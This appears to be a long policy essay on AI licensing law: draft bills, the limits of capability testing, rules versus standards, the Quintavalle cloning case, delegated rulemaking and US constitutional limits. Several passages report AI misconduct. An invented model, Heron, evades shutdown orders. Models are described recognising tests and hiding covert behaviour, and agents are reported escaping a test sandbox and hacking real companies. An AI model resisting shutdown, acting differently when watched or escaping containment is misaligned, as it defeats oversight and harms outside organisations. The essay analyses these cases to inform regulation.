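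The British draft requires developers to take precautions against "material improvements" in these skills and treats work designed to produce such an improvement as facilitating superintelligence, but it does not ban a model for having one of the skills. The American bill is much harsher. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and modifying the system's own functions.

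Reason objects that models in use today already have these traits, and quotes the sponsors' own announcement that AI can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". The objection is strong. Heron completes 30% of its developer's research tasks without help, so it automates some research on any ordinary reading. It is less clear whether that greatly accelerates research, because the remaining 70% could still limit the overall pace. The deception criterion is even easier to meet, since a model that can play a bluffing game can deceive a human. The list works if the sponsors want to stop today's frontier models, but it doesn't separate warning signs from ordinary competence.

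Section 6 of the British draft handles automated research better, because an inspector could apply its definition without measuring any capability. It covers AI systems that carry out AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that they set or materially influence its aims, designs or methods without a person having specified or approved these before each material stage. The inspector could check the company's records for that approval. However, a company might avoid the definition by having an engineer approve whatever the system proposes.

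### What tests could establish by 2026

Good testing can show that a model has an ability. For example, a model that takes over ten mock networks can take over networks of that kind. Before granting a licence, a regulator needs to know that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is much harder to show.

Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. *Project Naptime*, published in June 2024 by Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Google's Project Zero security team, repeated a hacking benchmark that Meta had released that spring, but gave the language models a debugger, a code browser, and room to reason and try again. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on one group of tasks and from 24% to 76% on a harder group. If a law had set the danger threshold at 50%, every model would have fallen below it in April and some would have exceeded it in June. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly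 Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed such techniques, including better tools and prompts, and estimated that most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 conversations and task records from 61 datasets. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

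This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as Heron's shutdown trials. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. After the training, the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Heron evaded six shutdown orders in 1,000, but it suspected a test in 310 trials, and nobody knows how it would have behaved in those trials if it had believed they were real.

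Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. When researchers at Princeton and elsewhere published SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems, in October 2023, the best model solved about 2%. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 72% of a checked subset of 500. Once most models score near the top, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Models may also have seen the questions in training. Researchers at Scale AI checked for this in 2024 by writing more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old problems.

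The gap between a test and real use is harder to fix. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) used 322 practical questions about laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while o3 scored 44%. The research group Active Site later had 153 beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. In results reported in 2026, 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. The people with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial doesn't show that the models were useless, and later models may help more. But a regulator who relied on the written test alone would have badly overestimated what a beginner could do with AI.

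Tests can also underestimate real danger. According to Mondaq, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had escaped from an environment built to test their hacking. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models with internet access. These incidents showed that the models could break into real companies, which a score on a mock network could only suggest, but a licensing system should not rely on such incidents for its evidence.

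### Leaving the question to an expert

Section 13(2) of the British draft lets a hypothetical expert decide whether an improvement is "material", so the law can keep up with the science without an amendment. Courts already do something similar in patent cases when they ask what a person skilled in the field would have found obvious.

Heron took over ten of the 20 networks, three more than its predecessor. Two careful, honest experts could disagree about what that shows. One would say that with only 20 networks, chance could easily explain the gap. The other would point out that no earlier model had taken over three of those ten, and that Heron took over 14 when given better tools. The first would answer that nobody gave those tools to the predecessor.

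Under English medical law since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor has generally not been negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment, so a split in the profession protects the doctor. Section 13(2) has no such rule for disagreements between experts. In a criminal trial, a jury that found both experts equally convincing should acquit, because the prosecution has to prove its case. A licensing regulator using the same definition could put the burden of proof on the applicant instead, and the same evidence would then lead to a refusal.

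Under section 13(3), official benchmark results would count as evidence but would not be conclusive. British road law has both conclusive tests and standards that serve only as evidence. A driver over the alcohol limit commits an offence however well he was driving, while a breach of the Highway Code is only evidence that a court may consider. Treating benchmarks like the Highway Code makes sense when they become less useful over time and their results depend on the testers' effort. It also reduces what a developer gains by training a model to do badly on the official test. But an honest developer who runs every prescribed test and stays under every threshold still can't be sure of having obeyed the law.

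That uncertainty also affects the recklessness offence. Under section 8, the prosecution must show a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop or facilitate superintelligence. It must also show that the person failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. If the work has resulted in a material improvement in a listed skill, the court presumes that the risk was substantial. If the developer broke a prescribed precaution connected with that risk, the breach is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

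The outcome for Heron's developer therefore depends heavily on whether three extra networks count as material. The developer could still argue that the improvement was unforeseeable or point to additional precautions. The court must consider both, along with any failure to act on warnings or test results. Careful testing therefore gives prosecutors evidence, but a developer who avoids testing risks being found to have given the danger too little thought.

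Section 8 is stricter than ordinary English criminal law. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords held that a defendant accused of reckless criminal damage must have been aware of the risk. Under section 8, a court could also convict someone who never thought about it. That standard is easier to defend for an AI company than for the two children in *R v G*, who had set fire to some newspapers, and the draft judges developers by what a person with their expertise would have done. It is harder to defend when experts can reasonably disagree about what "material" means, and courts may object to a criminal law that people cannot understand in advance.

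### When to fix the rule in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, is the best-known analysis of this choice. Kaplow argues that rules and standards differ in when someone works out what the law requires. A legislature or agency decides what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, so people have to predict the court's decision.

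Rules therefore cost more to write, while standards cost more to follow and to enforce. It makes sense for a government to study a chemical that thousands of businesses throw away every week and publish a rule about it, because it does the research once and everyone uses the answer. For a chemical that one laboratory might use once, it is cheaper to require safe disposal and deal with the details if something goes wrong. In simplified form, a rule is worth writing when:

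extra cost of writing the rule < number of cases × saving per case

A test is worth its development cost only if it saves at least that much in what developers spend on predicting the law and officials spend on applying it. As an invented example, suppose a reliable hacking test with a well-supported pass mark would cost £40 million to develop. If it stayed useful for two years and was used on 30 models, it would have to save about £1.3 million per model. If it became obsolete after six months and eight models, it would have to save £5 million per model. Short-lived benchmarks therefore favour a legal standard over a fixed test. The small number of frontier developers and the considerable differences between their models also favour a standard.

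Besides costs, Kaplow considers how the form of the law affects what people do. When finding out what a standard requires is expensive, some people will guess, and they may then do something harmful or avoid something harmless. A good rule they can look up prevents both mistakes. Kaplow also treats the choice between a rule and a standard as separate from how simple the law is. A compute threshold is a crude rule because it uses one number, but a 300-page testing protocol fixed in advance would also be a rule.

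For AI, the analysis favours a standard while the tests are poor, with rules replacing it as particular tests are shown to be reliable. But courts normally decide what a standard requires only after someone has acted, which is too late if the act caused a catastrophe. Courts would also decide few cases, and by the time they decided one, the developer might have replaced the model several times.

Licensing partly solves this. A regulator can apply a broad standard to a particular model and give the developer an answer before training or release. The developer has to wait for that answer, but doesn't risk prison by guessing wrong. So a vague definition is more tolerable in a licensing law than in a criminal ban like the British bill, as long as the offence is acting without a licence and the developer can tell whether it needs one.

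### Embryos made without fertilisation

British courts have already had to decide whether a licensing law covers a technology that its drafters didn't foresee. In 1982 the government appointed the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into human embryology. The inquiry led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a new authority. According to Westminster Brief, a speaker in the January debate recommended Warnock's inquiry as a model for superintelligence.

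Section 1 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and included an egg in the process of fertilisation. The definition seemed safe in 1990 because Parliament knew of no other way to make an embryo. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had made her by cell nuclear replacement, which does not involve fertilisation. A scientist replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with one from an ordinary body cell, then uses an electric pulse to start the egg dividing.

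The British government maintained that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 would cover human embryos made by cloning. Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the Pro-Life Alliance, asked the High Court to declare that it did not. He opposed cloning, but his argument implied that scientists could clone human embryos without a licence until Parliament passed a new law. In November 2001 Mr Justice Crane agreed with him. Within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency act making it a crime to place an embryo created other than by fertilisation in a woman. The new act did not regulate laboratory research on cloned embryos.

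The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2002, and the House of Lords unanimously upheld the reversal in March 2003. Lord Bingham started from Parliament's purpose. Parliament had considered a morally difficult field and chosen strict control, with "no free for all", and it could not have meant to leave out embryos made by a method it had never heard of. He read the reference to completed fertilisation as dealing mainly with when an egg legally becomes an embryo. The law's essential subject was live human embryos outside the body, however they were made.

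The judges also set limits, drawing on an earlier opinion by Lord Wilberforce. A court may apply an old act to a new development if the development belongs to the same class of facts or clearly falls within the act's purpose. It may not fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done had it considered the matter. Lord Bingham gave the example of an old law about dogs, which a court could apply to an animal that people have since come to regard as a dog, but not to a cat.

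Quintavalle also argued that the Act banned cloning if it covered cloning at all, because the authority could not license replacing the nucleus in "a cell of an embryo". The Lords rejected this too, because scientists put the new nucleus into an egg, which is not yet an embryo. Cloning research was therefore legal with a licence, and in 2004 the authority granted one to a team in Newcastle. In 2008 Parliament changed the definition of an embryo to include an egg undergoing any process capable of resulting in an embryo, and ministers can extend the definition further as science develops.

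This is much more encouraging for drafters than the American case about the MP3 player. A British training licence requirement might still apply after a similar change in method. If developers began to make powerful models by combining the weights of existing ones, with hardly any new training, a court could treat the result as the same kind of model, but it would be far less likely to read "10^26" as a smaller number. Drafters can help by stating the purpose clearly and by defining the product, with the method given as an example.

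But the courts in *Quintavalle* had the advantage that nobody seriously disputed what the laboratory would produce. A cloned embryo was alive and human, and could develop in much the same way as any other. More recently, scientists have grown structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, that closely resemble early embryos. Whether one of these is a "live human embryo" depends partly on whether it could develop into a baby, and nobody can ethically perform the experiment that would settle that question.

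## Leaving the technical rules to a regulator

Since 2008, British ministers have been able to extend the legal definition of an embryo without a new act of Parliament. This is an example of delegated rulemaking, in which a statute lets a minister or agency make detailed rules that are as binding as the statute itself. A framework statute sets aims and powers and leaves most of its content to such rules. An AI licensing law passed before the tests exist will almost have to be a framework statute, because nobody yet knows what the pass mark should be.

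### How officials make a rule

In the United States, most federal rules go through "notice and comment" under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency drafts a proposal, and the White House reviews significant ones, usually for up to 90 days. The agency then publishes the proposal with its reasons, and anyone may comment, typically for 30 to 60 days. After a second White House review, the agency publishes the final rule and must answer the significant comments when it does. A major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days later. Opponents can sue, and Congress can cancel the rule by joint resolution. The president would usually have to sign the resolution, so this rarely works except just after a change of president.

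Agency rulemaking is slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. Even defining a single term can delay a rule. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks and left an agency to define which incidents companies must report. Four years later, the definition was still not settled (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). An AI law that required developers to report a "critical safety incident" could easily face the same delay.

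Agencies may skip the comment period if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. Congress has also exempted export controls, which let the Commerce Department bring its revised chip rule into force in less than a week.

In Britain a government department writes the rules and issues them as a statutory instrument. It often consults the public first, sometimes because the act requires it. Parliament can then accept or reject the instrument but normally can't amend it. Under the negative procedure, the minister signs the instrument and it becomes law, by convention at least 21 days after it reaches Parliament. Either House can annul it within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve a draft first, which usually takes a couple of months. The two procedures differ less in practice, because the House of Commons last rejected an instrument in 1979.

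The EU AI Act combines several procedures. To change the 10^25 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, the Commission adopts a delegated act. It drafts the text, consults experts from the member states and normally takes public comments for four weeks. After adoption, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold within a year.

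Much of the detail on general-purpose models is in a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission's AI Office, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including the companies it would apply to. They began in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act.

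Technical standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have taken much longer. In 2023 the Commission asked two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025, and they missed that deadline. National standards bodies send delegates, many of whom work for companies, to the drafting committees. The national bodies then comment and vote, and the Commission decides whether to recognise the result. If it does, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal duty.

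### How much the bills delegate

The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, which Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced in the House of Lords in November 2023, delegates nearly as much as a legislature can. It provides for a regulator called the AI Authority, though not for licensing AI, and leaves even the regulator's creation to regulations made by a minister. The minister could later rewrite the authority's functions or dissolve it, after consulting whoever the minister thought appropriate. Regulations could also create offences and fines.

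Both Houses would have to approve all of these. But the negative procedure would be enough to change the duties of the AI officer whom every business using AI would need, and even wording that the bill inserts into the Companies Act 2006. Anyone voting for the bill would know the authority's general purpose but very little about what a company would have to do.

ControlAI's superintelligence bill requires more of the minister. Under section 13 of the May draft, the Home Secretary must make regulations prescribing the precautions developers must take against material improvements in the "precursor skills", such as hacking. The Home Secretary must first lay a "precautionary assessment" before Parliament. The assessment must set out the threat models, meaning the ways development work could produce a dangerous improvement, and explain how each precaution would reduce the risk. It must also give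 the evidence or reasoning for believing that the precautions are together adequate and no stricter than the threats require.

The Home Secretary must review this assessment at least every six months. That deadline does not apply to the regulations, which the Home Secretary only has to "keep under review". If a new threat appeared, the Home Secretary could describe it in the next assessment and leave the precautions unchanged, but would have to explain in the assessment why they were still enough.

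The draft's choice of procedures is odd. Both Houses must approve adding a new precursor skill or removing a computing supplier from a public register. But only the negative procedure is needed for the precautions, which developers must follow or commit an offence, and for the maximum fine for ignoring them.

New York's licensing bill, A3356, would let the state's department of state make "any and all necessary rules and regulations" on the use and control of advanced AI and on prohibited activities. Under the New York Assembly's text, the department could also adopt emergency rules lasting up to 120 days. It could readopt an emergency rule for another 120 days if it had formally proposed a permanent one. After that, it would have to wait 120 days before using the emergency power for a similar rule. The department would therefore have about eight months to finish the permanent rule before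 the emergency rule lapsed.

The bills also differ over who may update a compute threshold. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Secretary could propose a replacement for the 10^26 threshold, but the change would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. That is hardly easier than passing a new statute, so the original number would probably last for years. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts at 10^25 operations and has the head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust the number every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

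Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They note that the final draft of California's S.B. 1047 had lost its updating mechanism except for an inflation adjustment. They think legislators leave such powers out because they fear surprises for companies, overreach by the agency and a lack of expertise. Their remedies include reviews at fixed intervals and a purpose clause that limits later changes, for example by letting the regulator add only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk.

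A purpose clause of that kind would stop an official from using a law about catastrophes to license ordinary chatbots, but not from raising the threshold until no developer needed a licence. To prevent that, a legislature would also need to say which models the regulator may never exempt.

### Before the rules exist

A framework statute can be in force for months or years before the technical rules made under it take effect. Legislators have to decide what developers may do in the meantime. If they don't, developers may usually carry on as before.

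ControlAI's draft has this default for much of its content, perhaps by accident. The act would take effect three months after royal assent, but it would cover a precursor skill only once regulations had described it. The same is true of automated AI research, which the draft treats as a separate offence. Ministers must make both sets of regulations, but the draft sets no deadline for either, although it allows only six months for the rules on self-reporting and whistleblowing. In the meantime, the ban on superintelligence would apply, but the restrictions on work leading towards it would not cover anything.

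OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would also let developers proceed when officials fall behind. The most capable models would have to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan objects that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. The blueprint would also override state laws on frontier safety, and she warns that if Congress did this before the federal tests existed, developers would temporarily face neither state rules on frontier safety nor federal tests.

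The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or deploying one that was not already public, until the new department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules, The Standard reports. After that, developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

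The pause could last years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another new regulator with a technical job, in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, and they took effect a year after that. On the same schedule, the pause would last two and a half to three and a half years. Requiring the department to be "fully staffed" could extend it further, because few departments ever fill all their positions. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary only required the regulator to be "up and running".

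The ban on modifying models also looks too broad. A company that found its public model helping hackers would normally retrain it, but that would be illegal during the pause unless the bill makes an exception for safety fixes.

The two defaults also give companies opposite incentives. Companies that can carry on without rules gain from delay, while those that must wait for rules have good reason to lend the regulator experts and answer its questions quickly. But they would also have reason to press for any rules at all, however weak, and a department under attack for holding up a whole industry might well agree.

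The Hawley-Blumenthal bill takes a third approach and orders the government to build the tests first. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, with classified tests and red teams of specialists who attack a model as a skilled criminal or spy would. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including standards and licensing requirements based on the test results, then update it every year. Developers could not release a covered model unless they took part and gave the department whatever it asked for, which could include the model's weights.

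This fits the problem better than either of the other defaults, because the government learns something while it waits and most developers can keep working. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could take part, do very badly and still release the model. The bill does not restrict internal use either. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, says that testing before release is not enough and wants harmful incidents to be reported afterwards.

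The bill also leaves a smaller gap at the start, because it sets no separate starting date for its ban on releasing models outside the programme. The ban would apply from the day of enactment, but the department could take 90 days to create the programme. Read literally, the bill would halt the release of every new frontier model for up to three months. A court might well reject that reading, but with a minimum fine of $1 million a day, a developer would want Congress to add a sentence setting a starting date.

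### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act reached a deadline before its technical standards were ready. Its high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, cover AI in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Among other things, providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the standards were supposed to explain how to measure and document it.

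By early 2026 the standards were late. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, the Commission had also missed the February deadline for its guidance on which systems count as high-risk, its second missed deadline. Several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The European Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards or other support tools were available, arguing that delays would otherwise raise compliance costs and slow innovation. It also proposed final dates after which the duties would apply even if the tools were not ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates from the outset. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It moved the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, as the National Law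 Review reports, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery to August 2028.

Missing standards were the official reason for the postponement, or a large part of it. The second recital of the final text from the Council of the European Union refers to their "delayed preparation". But legislators chose to postpone the duties, which never legally depended on the standards. A company could have chosen its own method of measuring accuracy and defended it to the authorities, though that would have been expensive and uncertain, especially for small companies. The Commission was already trying to cut the cost of EU regulation, and the missing standards made a postponement easy to justify.

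The Commission first proposed a start date that depended on progress in writing the standards. Many of the people who write European standards work for companies that the standards will affect, so this would have given them a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that reason, unless companies expect legislators to move the dates again.

A licensing law could face the same delay, with higher stakes. When the EU's standards were late, companies could keep selling their products. If a licence requirement took effect before the regulator had any tests, the regulator would have to refuse everyone, approve models on little evidence or ask legislators for more time. The EU's experience suggests that legislators would agree to a delay, though they might feel less pressure to do so with only five to ten frontier developers waiting.

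### How far AI moves while officials write

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a way to put numbers on the delay. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the growth over any period would be:

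growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York emergency rule (120 days) | 3.9 | 1.1 | about 2 times |
| Review of the UK bill's threat assessment | 6 | 1.7 | about 3 times |
| Drafting of the EU's code of practice | 9.3 | 2.6 | about 6 times |
| Hawley-Blumenthal oversight plan (360 days) | 11.8 | 3.3 | about 10 times |
| Delay to the EU's listed high-risk uses | 16 | 4.4 | about 22 times |
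| Two-year American rulemaking | 24 | 6.7 | about 100 times |

Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. A hundredfold increase would take that to 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. By the time an agency published a test it had begun drafting for today's models, new models would be able to do a year of a person's work in one go. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. American rules take four years on average, which would imply growth of about 10,000 times, but that is too far ahead to forecast reliably.

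The time horizon does not measure danger, and a model with a hundred times the horizon is not a hundred times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so results on them are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Whether a 50% success rate is good enough also depends on the task. That rate would be useless for running a power station, but a hacker who can try again without being noticed may need only one success.

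Danger is also more likely to arrive in steps. Suppose breaking into a certain kind of bank takes a skilled person 200 hours, and the time horizon carries over to this work. A model with a 27-hour horizon would need 2.9 more doublings to reach 200 hours, which would take a little over ten months. Growth before the tenth month might matter little for that danger, and a regulator whose process takes two years would miss the moment when it mattered most. Better defences could delay that moment, since banks can use the same models to find their own weaknesses.

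Rapid progress makes some rules obsolete faster than others. A list of hacking tests with pass marks could be out of date before it takes effect, but a requirement to guard model weights, keep training records or have a named executive sign the application would last much longer. It would make sense to put the durable duties through the full procedure and let the regulator change the tests by a quicker route, such as the negative procedure.

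### Whether officials can be trusted with the choice

Giving a regulator the power to act quickly makes an old objection to delegation more pressing. Voters can hold legislators to account for their decisions, but unelected officials whom few voters could name would set the rule on which models are too dangerous. Courts set some limits on how much a legislature may delegate, but even within those limits, the officials may know too little about AI or be too close to the companies that know more.

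Regulators do lack expertise, but that is a weak argument for leaving the rules to legislators, who usually know less. Khan estimates that the Obernolte-Trahan draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks the main difficulty would be paying for secure facilities for classified work and for experts, who can earn far more at AI companies. The obvious recruits are people from those companies, and many will want to go back. She recommends barring staff from cases that involve a former employer and making them wait before they rejoin the industry.

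Industry influence is harder to deal with because it can occur without anyone behaving badly. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its measurements of AI-driven AI research with the leading developers, using figures they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines such a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, so even a neutral statute can become an industry regime. That seems right, and the concern is greater for a licence than for the blueprint's advisory evaluation, because a licensing benchmark would determine who may release a model.

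A3356 would give companies a more visible role. Its advisory council would comment on every rule and make non-binding recommendations on licences. The council would have 16 seats, 12 for state officials and four for members of the AI industry. No seats are reserved for independent scientists or consumer groups. The bill bars people who control the approval of a licence from having an interest in it, but this may not cover council members, since they only advise.

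Khan's main procedural safeguard is notice and comment, which makes an agency publish its reasons and hear from outsiders before it changes a binding rule. But in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not in the direction that others wanted. They studied more than 30 American rules and almost 1,700 comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Those rules were mostly obscure, and AI rules would attract far more attention, so the bias might be smaller. Still, an open comment period is of limited use to people who can't afford to write a detailed technical comment.

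The precautionary assessment in ControlAI's draft addresses a weakness that notice and comment does not fix. The Home Secretary would have to explain why the precautions are neither too weak nor too strict, and outside experts could publicly criticise the reasoning. But Parliament would not vote on the assessment, and the draft does not require the Home Secretary to consult anyone before writing it.

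Khan also questions whether private assessors should do the testing at all. Governments usually accredit them because there are too many products for officials to inspect, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government testers would not depend on the companies for their fees, and they could work more easily with classified information about weapons and hacking. They would still need the companies' help to run the models, and enough staff to test each new version before the developer finished the next.

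## What courts allow a licensing law to do

A developer that fails to get a licence can sue. In the United States it could argue that Congress gave the regulator too much of its own power, that the regulator went beyond its powers, that the law restricts speech or that the procedure was unfair. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines these challenges and concludes that Congress could write a federal licensing law that would survive them. Courts have hardly begun to apply the relevant legal doctrines to AI models, so most of the argument relies on analogies with cases about encryption software, phone subsidies and parade permits.

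The limits on Congress and federal agencies do not apply to New York's licensing bill, A3356, because each state has its own rules on delegation. But the limits on restricting speech and on unfair procedure also apply to the states.

### How much Congress can hand over

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which cannot delegate it. But Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle", a test courts have used since 1928. Congress must make clear what policy the agency has to pursue and where the agency's power ends, so that a court can tell whether the agency has obeyed.

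Only two delegations of power have failed this test, both in 1935. One let the president ban petroleum shipments without any criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve codes of conduct for whole industries with almost no standards to guide him. The Supreme Court has since upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set air quality limits "requisite to protect the public health".

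In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Phone companies pay for the fund at a rate that Congress did not cap, and which reached 25.2% of their relevant revenue in early 2022. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three.

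The part of the ruling most useful for AI let an agency update a definition as technology advanced. Congress had described the subsidised services as an "evolving level" for the agency to revise. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a definition based on landlines would have become obsolete long ago. The agency could update the list because Congress had fixed the criteria: a service had to be essential, widely used and affordable.

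An AI law could likewise set a standard and leave the tests to the regulator. Letting the regulator license models "as it sees fit" would come close to the statutes the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. But it would probably be enough to require the regulator to refuse any model that substantially increases the risk of a mass-casualty attack and to keep its tests up to date, even if no test existed when the law passed. The Court asks for more guidance when a power affects the whole economy, as AI licensing might. Its own example of such a power, however, was setting air quality standards, and it accepted "public health" as enough guidance for that.

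Congress also cannot let private companies regulate other companies. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a replacement under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency approved them. In *Consumers' Research* the Court added that an agency's approval is enough, however readily given. Under the FRONTIER Act, private assessors report on developers but only the Secretary of Commerce can order a suspension, so this part of the bill looks safe. A law that automatically blocked a release when a model failed a private tester's evaluation would be riskier.

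Lawyers disagree about how long Congress will keep this freedom. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Court has not revived it since four justices signalled support for doing so in 2019. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down a statute under the doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority in 2025, suggested a stricter test for agencies whose heads the president cannot dismiss at will. The independent licensing body that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 could face that objection, but a licensing office inside the Commerce Department would avoid it.

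### What an agency may read into its statute

Under the major questions doctrine, courts let an agency use a power of great economic or political importance only if a statute clearly grants it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine and held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use its general power over emissions to push power companies away from coal.

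Mark and Scher are certain that AI licensing is a major question, and they find no existing agency with clear authority to license frontier models. The closest existing authority is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023 to demand information from AI developers. Nobody challenged his order in court before President Trump revoked it. But Congress wrote the act to help the government obtain supplies, and Mark and Scher think that using it to keep models off the market would be too easy to challenge.

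In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that President Trump could not use an emergency powers act to impose tariffs, because the power to "regulate" imports did not include taxing them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, and that courts should be sceptical when a president relies on an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). But only two justices joined his discussion of the doctrine, so it is not binding precedent, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, had written in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

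It therefore remains unclear whether a president could license AI models under a national security law without explicit permission from Congress. A statute that plainly required a licence for frontier models would remove most of this uncertainty. The doctrine could still matter if the regulator later stretched "frontier model" to cover ordinary business software.

When a statute was unclear, judges also used to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But they may conclude that Congress wanted the agency to choose. The ruling's examples, which the Cato Institute quotes, include statutes that "expressly delegate" the power to define a term and those that use flexible words such as "reasonable".

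Two invented clauses show the difference:

> **Silent:** No person may deploy a model with a dangerous hacking capability without a licence.

> **Express:** No person may deploy a model with a dangerous hacking capability without a licence. The Secretary shall define "dangerous hacking capability" by regulation and review the definition every six months. The definition shall cover only abilities that substantially increase the risk of serious damage to critical infrastructure.

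Suppose the Secretary decides that taking control of ten out of 20 mock company networks is dangerous, as the invented model Heron did. Under the silent clause, Heron's developer can ask a judge to decide afresh what "dangerous hacking capability" means. The judge may find the Secretary's reasoning persuasive but need not follow it. Under the express clause, the judge asks whether the definition stays within the limits Congress set and whether the Secretary had good reasons for it. The Secretary could also raise the threshold to 15 networks as defences improved, whereas under the silent clause a court's reading would normally stand until Congress changed the law.

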